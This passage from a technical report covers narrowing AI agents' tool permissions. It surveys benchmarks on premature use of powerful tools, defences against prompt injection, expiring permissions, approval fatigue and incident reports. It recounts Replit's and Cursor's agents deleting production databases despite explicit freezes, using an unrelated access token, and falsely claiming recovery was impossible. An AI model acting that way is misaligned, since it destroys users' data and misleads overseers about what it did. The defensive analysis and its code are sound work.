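The third column is the benchmark's official measure, which can make a model look much more careful than it is. Kimi K2.5 usually tried all three standard tools before using a powerful one, so the official measure didn't count most of its calls to powerful tools. Those calls were still unnecessary, because every standard tool works on the second attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This was safe, but it left about 80% of the tasks unfinished.

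Parkinson and colleagues then labelled each tool's description with a privilege level (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after an error. The labels alone mostly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. Together, the labels and the instruction reduced GPT-5.2's use of powerful tools from 16.0% to 2.4% of scenarios, and raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

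To check whether the added text itself was responsible, Parkinson and colleagues replaced the privilege labels with response times. This didn't reduce premature use of powerful tools in any model, and it significantly increased it in two. The result modestly supports putting accurate hints in tool descriptions.

The percentages depend on more than the model. Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% on the same scenarios. The two studies ran the models differently and presented the tools in different orders. These figures are therefore more reliable for broad comparisons between models than for predictions about a particular application.

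### How many wrong writes to expect in 1,000 calls

With that caution, we can roughly estimate how many wrong writes the shop's agent would make, counting a write as wrong if it uses a more powerful tool when a standard one would do. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 calls that write data and can choose either tool each time. At GPT-5.2's first-call rate of 0.9%, we would expect 9 wrong writes. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 0.2%, we would expect 2, but that rate comes from a single case in 544, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

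The estimate doesn't include writes that use the right tool with the wrong arguments, which were a common failure in τ-bench. It does include some writes that did what the user wanted in an unnecessarily risky way.

If errors were independent, the number of wrong writes would have a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.009 × 0.991), or about 3. About 95% of batches of 1,000 calls would contain between 3 and 15 wrong writes. The shop could plan for a small, fairly steady number of errors and correct them as they occurred.

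But errors are probably not independent, because some tasks are much harder than others. GPT-4o passed 61.2% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt. If every attempt at every task had that chance of success, the probability of passing a task eight times in a row would be 0.612⁸, or about 2%. Yao and colleagues measured just under 25%. The model could do some tasks reliably and failed repeatedly at others. Likewise, if the shop's model confuses `card_payments` with `gift_cards` once, it may do so whenever someone reports a problem with gift cards.

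An outage can also cause many errors at once. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without tool failures, but escalated prematurely in 56.6% of scenarios with them. If 100 of 1,000 tasks happened during an outage, we would expect about 57 errors in those 100 tasks and 73 in the other 900. The tasks run during the outage would produce over 40% of the errors, while staff were already busy with the outage.

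If errors on different calls are dependent, the expected number is still 9, assuming the average rate is right, but long periods without errors and sudden clusters of them are more likely. A week without errors is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if calls were independent.

### Limiting which tools the agent may call

The simplest limit in AgentDojo is a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model picks the tools it needs for the user's task, and the program withholds the rest. The attacker therefore can't influence the choice. With this filter, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5% of cases. It worked well because many users' tasks only required reading data, while the attacker's goal required writing it.

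The filter can't help when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of the test cases. In the shop, a request to correct customer 1182's address requires `update_customer`, and so does an attack that changes customer 1128's address. The filter's protection also depends on each conversation having only one task. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until a later task makes the right tool available.

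Other designs enforce a policy that doesn't depend on the model's choice. CaMeL (2025) uses isolation to control what information each part of the system can access (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*). Progent (2025) applies privilege policies to tool calls. It can narrow an agent's policy automatically but needs approval to widen it (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*). Ji and colleagues argue that most designs like Progent focus on simple prompt injection and single tool calls, and miss attacks that develop over a long conversation or pass between agents.

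Their own system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which fixed rules apply whatever the agent or user tries to do. Someone labels every agent, tool and document database in advance and writes rules about how information may flow between them. SEAgent records the flow as the agent works, then allows a call, blocks it or asks the user. In a smart home, a rule could prevent a guest's message from triggering a call that opens the front door.

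Ji and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another benchmark for prompt injection. On separate tests of ordinary work, SEAgent matched the task success of an unprotected agent, while IsolateGPT, an earlier design that separates tools from each other, lost up to 34% in task success. But SEAgent's threat model assumes that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile text prompts them to. Agents in ToolPrivBench often picked unnecessarily powerful tools with no attacker present, which contradicts this assumption. The attack tests therefore don't measure how often SEAgent would stop an agent's honest mistakes.

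### Hiding dangerous tools until they are needed

The agent program can hide a tool from the model instead of judging a call after the model requests it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes a method that determines at each step which tools the model can see. The developer gives every tool a risk label and lists what must be true before the model may use it. For example, `send_email` stays hidden until the program has recorded `recipient_confirmed`.

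The program also prefers safer plans. In the experiments, it chose the plan with the lowest score, calculated as the number of calls plus λ times the plan's total risk, where λ set the penalty for risk. A high-risk tool counted as 4 and a medium-risk tool as 1. For example, if a task could be completed with either one high-risk call or four low-risk calls, the safe plan would score 4. At λ = 0.5, the dangerous plan would score 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the program would choose it. At λ = 1, the dangerous plan would score 5, so the program would choose the safe one. When a low penalty leads the program to choose the dangerous plan, the program still hides the high-risk tool, so the task fails. In the tests, λ = 0.5 caused failures in half of the tasks that required authorisation, and λ = 2 caused none.

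Iyer and Babu tested seven hosted models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 80 tasks designed to encourage the use of a high-risk tool. They ran 240 trials with injected instructions for each model and method. An existing filter, which shows only the next tool needed for the task but doesn't account for risk, let the attacker's call through in 25% of trials. Their new method reduced this to zero, and every model still completed all the tasks that required authorisation.

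All seven models had the same 25% rate because of how the test was designed. The existing filter exposed a dangerous shortcut in 20 of the 80 tasks, and every model took it each time. Where possible, the test also forced models to choose a tool, so they had little opportunity to refuse. The experiment is good evidence that a model can't call a tool the program withholds, but it doesn't measure how easily models obey injected instructions.

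The protection also depends on what counts as authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let injected text create the authorising facts, attacks again succeeded in 25% of trials. Some facts were weak even without forgery. For example, reading a file was enough to establish `deletion_approved`, although no person had approved anything. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and acknowledge that they still need to test the method on a benchmark they didn't design.

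For the shop, this method is most useful because ordinary code can decide when a tool appears. The code could hide `update_customer` until a staff member opens a customer's request. Once the tool was visible, though, the agent could still give it a wrong address or customer number.

### Permissions that expire

Under the elastic least-privilege proposal by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time. Its owner sets the baseline and the outer limit, and the organisation's security team forbids certain combinations. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, and the program shows the model how much of the budget each permission would use.

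The forbidden combination in the example is untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. Each permission uses part of a budget, and the program multiplies that amount by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the three properties the session already has. The multiplier is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two, and the program refuses any permission that would add the third, regardless of the budget. The session keeps these properties after the permission expires, because the model may still have the sensitive data in its conversation.

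In a simulated attack, a public page contains instructions for a coding agent to collect private code and publish it. The program blocks publication, but the agent still gets access to eight private code repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and don't present the simulation as an experiment, so it doesn't measure real rates of attack or task success. The later experiment with privilege labels tests whether seeing the labels changes an agent's choices, but it doesn't test the proposal's budget or expiring permissions.

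In-process tools would be hard to fit into this design, which requires every agent action to go through the component that issues permissions. The shop's `update_customer` handler already holds a working database session, so it doesn't need to request one. If the agent's permission to edit customers expired, the session would still work unless the shop also checked the permission inside the handler or closed the session.

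### What the simulations leave out

Simulation lets an agent fail safely, but it also removes many of the ways a small error becomes a large one. In AgentDojo and τ-bench, a tool changes an object and the test checks the result. No later commit makes the change permanent, so these tests can't detect a handler that saves an address before the staff member has agreed to it. They also check only the data in the simulated state. If `update_customer` left a wrong entry in a separate cache, a test that compared only customer rows would still pass.

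Most of the tools in these experiments are fixed functions with typed arguments, like `set_flag`. Results for such tools don't transfer to Tidewave's `project_eval`, which can change objects that no test author thought to list. AppWorld comes closer because its agents write programs, but those programs still work through the functions the apps provide.

The tests also have only one simulated customer talking to the agent, and no one else uses the shop. A wrong flag in one of four workers would have different effects there than in an application serving 200 requests a second. ToolPrivBench has no working application behind its tools. It returns prepared success or error messages, so researchers can study the model's choice but not the damage that follows.

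The papers on these experiments report no tests with live feature flags or with two simultaneous tool calls on a shared database session. Such tests would be fairly easy to build. A researcher could start four copies of a small web application, send them ordinary traffic and count the customers affected by a wrong flag before someone noticed it. To test shared sessions, the researcher could run two correct handlers at the same time and check whether one committed the other's unfinished change.

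## Incident reports: what happened when live systems were changed

Incident reports are the best record of what happens when someone changes a live system with paying customers and forgotten old code. Some of the best-documented cases involve no agent, but they are still relevant to a tool like `set_flag` because software responds to a flag's value in the same way whether a person or a model set it.

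### A reused flag at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost over $460 million on trades it made because a flag had a different meaning on one of its eight servers. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets.

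The flag was sent with customers' orders to a program that split each one into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. It had originally switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. In 2012, Knight's developers reused the flag to switch on a new feature, intending to delete Power Peg at the same time. A technician then missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked his work. On that server, the flag still started Power Peg.

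Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the step that counted them and hadn't retested the function. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

In the shop, one worker could have a different flag value from the other three. At Knight, the flag's value was correct everywhere but the code that read it differed, so inspecting the flag could not have revealed the fault. This also made the fault hard to reverse. When Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, orders with the flag were still arriving, and they started Power Peg on those servers too.

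Before the market opened that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails, each containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit wasn't connected to the program sending the orders, so the program continued long after Knight had exceeded it. The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left the program with those that entered it. That comparison would have checked the program's effects without requiring anyone to know about the flag.

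The order is unusually good evidence because a regulator investigated the company and published a detailed timeline. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying most of the order's findings (SEC, 2013).

### Two configuration changes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, so its faults can make other companies' sites unavailable. Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November 2025 to a database permissions change, which was part of a project to make access control more precise.

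The change let database users see details of more tables. One query, which produced a file for Cloudflare's bot detector, didn't specify a database and began to return duplicate entries. The file grew beyond the 200 entries that the software on Cloudflare's machines could accept, and much of that software crashed when it loaded the file. Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled, but doubling its usual 60 or so entries would not have taken it past 200.

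Cloudflare's systems produced a new file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network, but at first only part of the database had the new permissions. Some files were therefore good and others bad, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered. This confused engineers, who initially suspected an attack. The shop's staff would have similar trouble, on a smaller scale, diagnosing a flag that was wrong in only one worker.

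Errors began at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic had recovered by 14:30, and the last services by 17:06. Cloudflare (2025) later said the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't match those times, and the reason isn't clear.

The outage of 5 December 2025 is closer to a `set_flag` call. According to Cloudflare's report (2025), engineers were gradually rolling out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so the engineers switched it off.

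They used a kill switch, a setting for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule, and followed their written procedure. But this setting went through a different system, which sent changes to every server within seconds. Older software on those servers correctly skipped the disabled rule, then tried to read the results the rule would have produced and returned an error page because there were none. The bug had been there for years, but nobody had used the kill switch on that kind of rule before.

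The change reached the whole network within a minute, and automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident two minutes later. Engineers took another 21 minutes to reverse the change. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. Neither report estimates the financial cost, much of which probably fell on the unavailable websites.

A check on the setting's name and value would have allowed this change, because both were valid. The reason for the change was also sensible, so an agent with the same kill switch could easily have made it. Trying the change on a few servers first and watching for errors would have been more likely to catch the problem. Cloudflare has since built a system that does this for configuration changes, including control flags, and can reverse them automatically. Cloudflare's own assessment is that its completed work would have prevented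 both outages, which fits the causes it described.

### Replit's agent and a shared database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary language. After nine days, the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes. According to SaaStr, he warned it eleven times in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce such a freeze. The freeze was only text that the model read. The agent could still write to the live data because Replit used a single database for development and production, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

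The agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds". Several news reports repeated the phrase, but the public accounts give no measured time for the deletion.

The agent also wrote that recovery was impossible. In a post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin said he tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked. He later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

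Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised a refund and an investigation. Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases, with the agent limited to the development one by default. It also improved its rollback function, gave the agent access to documentation about it, and started work on a planning mode in which the agent couldn't change anything. Separating the databases is the most important of these changes because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. SaaStr points out that the planning mode wouldn't enforce a freeze on an agent that was allowed to write code.

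### PocketOS and a token made for another job

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its founder used Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent encountered mismatched credentials, then deleted the disk that held the production database.

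Crane, the founder, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He hadn't known that it could also delete disks, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation before carrying out the request. Crane says the deletion took 9 seconds, too little time for anyone to notice and step in.

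Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which doesn't name the customer but reproduces the same request with the same disk identifier. Both writers agree that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, but they disagree about whether Crane could have used a narrower one. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one that works only in a single project or environment, and admits that Railway's design steered people towards the broadest.

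A token limited to staging would presumably have stopped this request. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are mainly limited in where they work, and Crane wanted to limit what his token could do. Railway offers finer permissions for outside apps that act on a user's behalf, but Crane needed a token for his own command line.

### Whether PocketOS lost its data

Early reports, including one in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, said that PocketOS had lost months of customers' data. Crane's post gave the same impression. He wrote it more than 30 hours after the deletion, when he had restored a three-month-old backup and Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

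Railway later recovered the database. According to Abdelwahab, the customer is running again "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported the recovery, and the AI Incident Database entry now mentions it. The early reports were reasonable at the time but are now out of date. Only the claim that all the data was recovered depends mainly on Railway, which has an obvious interest in making it.

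Crane had also reported that the backups disappeared with the disk. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion also applied to the backups and made them look unavailable in Railway's control panel, but that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters.

All the data was eventually recovered, but the delay disrupted the rental companies' business. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

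### What Railway changed

Railway's control panel already waited 48 hours before deleting a disk, so that customers could change their minds. Its API, which the agent used, deleted disks immediately. A Railway employee had explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a disk a customer lost on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API and also began delaying the deletion of backups.

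It is unclear which deletions the change covers. Abdelwahab writes that all deletions now wait 48 hours. Railway, replying in sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, mentions only the request that deletes a disk. In June, the user whoszsubham (2026) asked for help in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* after deleting a whole project from the command line. Railway's support staff replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made in the control panel.

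Deleting a project may follow a different path from deleting a disk, or the support staff may have repeated the old policy. Either way, a customer would be unwise to rely on the delay without first testing it on a disposable project.

### Why the agents' confessions explain little

Both agents wrote apologetic explanations when their users asked what had happened. Replit's agent said it had panicked when its queries returned no results. Cursor's agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of checking. Crane treats the Cursor agent's reply as a confession, as did many headline writers.

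These replies are generated text, not logs. When Crane asked his question, the conversation already contained the deletion and the rules against it, so the model could produce a plausible apology whatever had led to the deletion. Nobody has shown that its explanation matches the computation that produced the request to Railway. In the Replit case, the agent's claim that recovery was impossible was easy to check, and it was wrong.

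Abdelwahab's explanation has a similar weakness. He writes that the agent thought deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else. This may be true, but Railway's records could show only the request and the token sent with it.

The circumstances of the incidents are better supported. Crane says the rules quoted in the confession match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's settings, so there is some evidence, apart from the confession, that written rules didn't prevent the deletion. There is similar evidence that Lemkin's eleven warnings didn't work. In both cases, the agent also had access to live data that it didn't need for its task. A developer can remove that access without knowing why the model used it.

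People also confuse test and live systems. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that problem and not looking for similar ones.

### How these cases differ from in-process tools

Neither agent used a tool that ran inside the live application's process. Cursor's agent used a credential to call an outside company's API, and Replit's agent ran on a development platform that had access to the production database. There seems to be no public report of an in-process tool damaging a live application. The two cases are therefore evidence about excessive authority in general, and applying them to the shop requires further argument.

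The PocketOS deletion would be difficult to repeat with the shop's fixed tools. Even if the model makes a mistake, `update_customer` can't search a disk for tokens, though a code-evaluating tool such as Tidewave's `project_eval` could.

Replit's failure would apply more directly to in-process tools, because an in-process handler uses whatever database its application is connected to. If a developer starts a test copy of the shop with the live database's address in its settings, a tool call she considers harmless changes real customers' records.

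Recovery could be harder with an in-process tool. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, started by docrocket-mad, a Railway customer had lost his production tables to a command that ran inside the database. He asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS had received. Another participant replied that Railway's safeguards cover disk deletion, but this disk was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. Railway couldn't reverse the command unless the customer had his own backup.

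The reply doesn't identify its author as Railway staff, but the reasoning is sound. A handler with a database session sends the same kind of command. If a faulty `update_customer` call overwrites 50,000 addresses, the hosting company sees a healthy disk and ordinary traffic, and a 48-hour delay on deleting disks doesn't help.

### Which incidents become public

A mistake by an agent appears in the public record only if somebody notices the damage, connects it to the agent and decides to publish. A deleted database is likely to meet all three conditions, because everyone notices the loss, the request is usually in a log, and an angry customer has a good reason to post about it. Crane also hoped that publicity would put pressure on Railway.

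Less dramatic cases get much less attention. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the Railway user johanstivenrengifo reported that Railway's own agent had deleted a disk with about 400 MB of database backups while investigating a connection error. The thread has no replies, and nobody else seems to have confirmed or disputed the report. In *Poll*, Sutter writes that he regularly hears of agents, across companies and industries, deleting production data or acting after someone told them not to. His account suggests that many incidents stay private, but we can't estimate how many from it. An informal poll about harm from agents is also likely to attract people who have seen such harm.

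A made-up calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose agents delete 1,000 databases and set 1,000 wrong flags in the memory of single workers. If companies trace 90% of the deletions to the agent and publish 5% of those, we would expect to read about 45 of them. A wrong flag is harder to trace because it may leave no record. If companies trace only 10% of the flags and publish 1% of those, we would expect to read about one. Deletions would then look 45 times as common as wrong flags, even though both happened equally often. There would also be a 37% chance of finding no public report of a wrong flag.

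Nobody knows how often agents make such mistakes on live systems. The absence of public incidents with in-process tools could mean that the mistakes are rare, that few companies use these tools on live systems, or that the resulting faults look like ordinary bugs. We can't calculate a rate from the deletions that did become public either, because we don't know how many times agents worked on live databases without deleting anything.

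## Designs that keep the tool in the process and narrow what it can change

A developer can limit the damage from a wrong tool call without knowing how often agents make one. If the shop keeps its flags in a shared service, one wrong `set_flag` call affects 18,000 requests in 90 seconds, and one faulty `update_customer` call can overwrite 50,000 addresses. The support staff need to pause a broken payment method and correct one customer's address. If the developer rebuilds the two tools around those tasks, both can stay in the shop's process and do far less damage.

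### A handle with one method

In place of the whole `flags` object, the rebuilt `set_flag` handler receives a narrowed handle with a single method:

```python
class PaymentPauser:                    # the shop's own code creates this
    def __init__(self, flags):
        self._flags = flags
    def pause(self, method):
        self._flags.set(method, False)

def pause_tool(pauser):                 # the handler never receives `flags`
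    @tool("pause_payment_method", "Stop offering a payment method",
          PAUSE_SCHEMA)
    async def pause_payment_method(args):
        pauser.pause(args["method"])
        return text("paused")
    return pause_payment_method
```

The handler can no longer replace the flag provider or switch a feature on, because `PaymentPauser` has no method for either. If the handler's author used `setattr` carelessly, a bad argument would break the pause tool but not the checkout. But the underscore in `_flags` is only a Python convention and doesn't stop other code from reaching the whole object.

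Toolkits already have a place to put such an object. OpenAI's *Context management* describes a context object that the developer attaches to an agent's run. Every handler in that run receives the object, but the model doesn't. LangChain, another toolkit, similarly hides a `runtime` parameter from the model. But hiding an object from the model doesn't narrow what handlers can do with it. Handlers in OpenAI's toolkit can read the context object, write to it and call its methods, so a shop that put its database session there would give every handler the whole session.

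### The customer comes from the server's record

The `update_customer` tool lets the model choose the customer. In the rebuilt version, ordinary code makes that choice before the model runs:

```python
def tools_for(request):
    ticket = tickets.get(request.ticket_id)     # the request staff opened
    if not may_edit(request.user, ticket.customer_id):
        return []
    editor = AddressEditor(ticket.customer_id, actor=request.user.id)
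    return [address_tool(editor)]
```

`update_customer(id, fields)` becomes `change_address(address)`, so neither the model nor a stranger's message can pick another customer.

Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* recommends the same change for a chat agent that looks up orders. If the agent has a general `execute_sql` tool and permission to read the whole order table, a customer can trick it into returning another customer's orders. Instructing the agent to enforce the access rules usually isn't enough. The safer tool, `lookup_active_order`, filters orders by an identity the agent can't control.

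Developers can also keep the argument and compare it with the server's record. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents* has a sample function that runs before each tool call and blocks it if the user ID in the arguments differs from the one in the session. In the Python version, both lookups return `None` when the value is missing, so a call without a user ID passes if the session has none either. The Go version blocks that call. These samples are only illustrations, but they show why removing the argument is better than checking it.

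If the shop's software served several merchants, each merchant would be a tenant, and the tenant's identity should also come from the server's record. *Session-Aware MCP Tools for Multi-User Agent Systems* (2026), a developer's blog post, lists ways a shared tool server can fail even when every argument is valid. For example, a cache keyed only on the tool's name and input can return one tenant's data to another. The post offers design advice and no measurements, but the same cache problem exposed customer 1182's address to strangers.

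The server's record can also be wrong or out of date. A staff member may open the wrong customer's request, or a manager may withdraw the staff member's permissions halfway through a long conversation. Running `may_edit` again inside the handler, with a freshly loaded user, fixes only the permissions problem.

### Closed lists instead of free text

`PaymentPauser` still accepts any name, so it could switch off any of the 40 flags. The schema closes that gap:

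```python
PAUSE_SCHEMA = {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"method": {
        "enum": ["card_payments", "gift_cards", "bank_transfer"]}},
    "required": ["method"],
    "additionalProperties": False,
}
```

In Python, Anthropic's short notation for schemas can't express a closed list, so the developer has to write out the full schema as above. This is only a little more work, but it makes the loose version easier to write. `pause` should repeat the check because other code in the shop may call it with a name that wasn't checked against the schema.

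*Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a design for coding agents, generalizes this kind of limit. A capability is a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is a type of effect, such as writing a file, and φ is a test on the arguments. The program holds the capabilities, and a call goes ahead only if one of them has the right effect type and its test returns true. For the pause tool, φ tests whether the method is one of the three allowed. File paths are harder to test than a fixed list of methods because several spellings can lead to the same file, so the design converts each path to a standard form first.

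The address can't come from a closed list, but the new schema replaces the open-ended `fields` object with a single string, so the model can no longer set an administrator attribute, and the tool can change one field of one row instead of any of 600,000.

But a delivery address determines who gets the parcel, so a thief could steal it by changing that one field. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a payment tool that an allowlist permits by name, which leaves the model free to choose the recipient. It marks such parameters as authority-sensitive. Their values must be fixed before execution or come from a specified field in the result of a declared earlier tool call, and the model may freely choose only the other parameters. The shop could do something similar by having customers enter a new address on a form after logging in. The agent would then pick which submitted form to apply, and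 text in an email could not supply the address.

### At most 5% of traffic for 10 minutes

Even a permitted pause can be wrong, so the shop can also limit how many customers it affects and for how long. The next version of `pause` leaves the staff's own settings alone and records a temporary exception:

```python
def pause(self, method):
    if method not in ALLOWED:
        raise Refused("not a payment method")
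    with self._pauses.lock():               # one change at a time
        if self._pauses.any_since(hours=1):
            raise Refused("a person must look first")
        self._pauses.add(method, percent=5, expires=now() + 600)

def is_on(name, customer_id):               # what the checkout calls
    p = pauses.get(name)
    if p and now() < p.expires and customer_id % 100 < p.percent:
        return False
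    return flags.get(name)
```

The pause applies to customers whose number ends in 00 to 04, which is 2,500 of the 50,000. Because the code selects by customer, not by request, nobody sees the card option disappear on one page and return on the next. The expiry time is part of the record that the checkout reads, so no job has to run to end the pause after ten minutes, and a worker crash can't make it permanent.

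If requests are spread evenly across customers, a wrong pause now affects 5% of the 200 requests a second, or 10. Over 90 seconds, that is 900 requests instead of 18,000. If nobody notices, the pause expires after ten minutes, having affected 6,000 requests. A pause from the original tool would have affected 120,000 in that time and continued.

These figures depend on the line that refuses a second pause within an hour. Without it, an agent that kept renewing a mistaken pause would affect 36,000 requests an hour, and an agent that paused all three methods would leave 2,500 customers with no way to pay. *AgentCap* (2026), a system that issues agents narrow permissions, provides some evidence that limits on time and quantity are weak without limits on content. In a test with three malicious calls, the full system blocked all three. A simpler version that checked only the permissions' lifetime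 and a budget of calls let eight calls through before the budget ran out. The test was a small scenario built to isolate this mechanism, so it shows how the limits work but not how often real attacks would succeed.

The limit also makes the tool less useful, because when card payments really have failed, 95% of customers still see an option that doesn't work. The agent's pause then serves as a trial, and staff can compare completed checkouts in the two groups before extending it to everyone. Cloudflare adopted gradual rollout for its configuration changes for a similar reason. A shop that loses more from a slow response than from a wrong one might reasonably set the limit at 50%.

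Fixed numbers suit a tool with one purpose. For agents whose task isn't known in advance, *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes that a language model write a short-lived lease of permissions for each task. The model would base the lease on the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tools' schemas and the running environment. The lease can narrow what the user is authorised to do but never widen it, and deterministic code checks it before any change takes effect. A badly written lease could still allow more than the task needs.

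### One session and one row per call

The address tool needs a transaction that belongs to it alone:

```python
def set_address(self, new):
    with Session(engine) as session, session.begin():
        result = session.execute(
            update(Customer)
            .where(Customer.id == self._customer_id)
            .values(address=new))
        if result.rowcount != 1:
            raise WrongRowCount(result.rowcount)
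    return "saved"
```

If the condition is missing and the update matches 50,000 rows, the wrong count raises an exception that leaves the `with` block, and the database discards every change. The block is inside the handler, so the rollback happens before Anthropic's toolkit catches the exception. The program returns "saved" only after the commit. A count of zero also raises the exception, so the model doesn't receive a success message for a customer who doesn't exist.

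Separate sessions keep calls from interfering with each other, but related calls no longer succeed or fail together. Adam and colleagues describe the same problem in longer tasks. If a program blocks the fourth of five calls, the first three have already taken effect. They suggest treating all the calls from one user prompt as one transaction, but they haven't built this.

The count also leaves out rows that the database changes automatically in response to the statement, because it covers only the rows that the statement itself matched. A rollback can't recall an email or clear a cache, so the handler should send emails and clear caches after the commit.

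### Asking a person first

Some calls are too consequential for an agent to make alone, such as extending a pause from 5% of customers to all of them. For these, the handler can store the proposed change and return "waiting for approval". To approve it, a staff member clicks a button on an ordinary page of the shop, and the code behind that button makes the change. In the blog post on session-aware tools, an approval covers one tool, one conversation and one narrow action, and expires after 300 seconds.

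Asking for approval works only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts concern harmless commands that users are right to approve.

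The controlled experiment that Anthropic describes is more informative. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing these prompts with its own automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

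*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study with no product at stake, found a lower but still substantial approval rate. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to judge every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching requests (40.3%). Thirty of those approvals were for a harmless call to an airport. Excluding that call, participants approved 32% of the overreaching requests, which included reading private messages and buying a lounge pass.

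Another 35 people in Yan's study set a rule in advance (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of consequence. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about (66.8%). They saw fewer prompts than the first group, about 11 instead of 18, and approved a larger share of them. The groups aren't directly comparable, because each person's rules determined which prompts appeared, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will read carefully if a program asks them less often.

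Developers don't appear to be much better at reviewing what agents do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% said so, which was not significantly lower than among the others. The share was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), so warning developers about the risks may not change their habits. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and automated ones.

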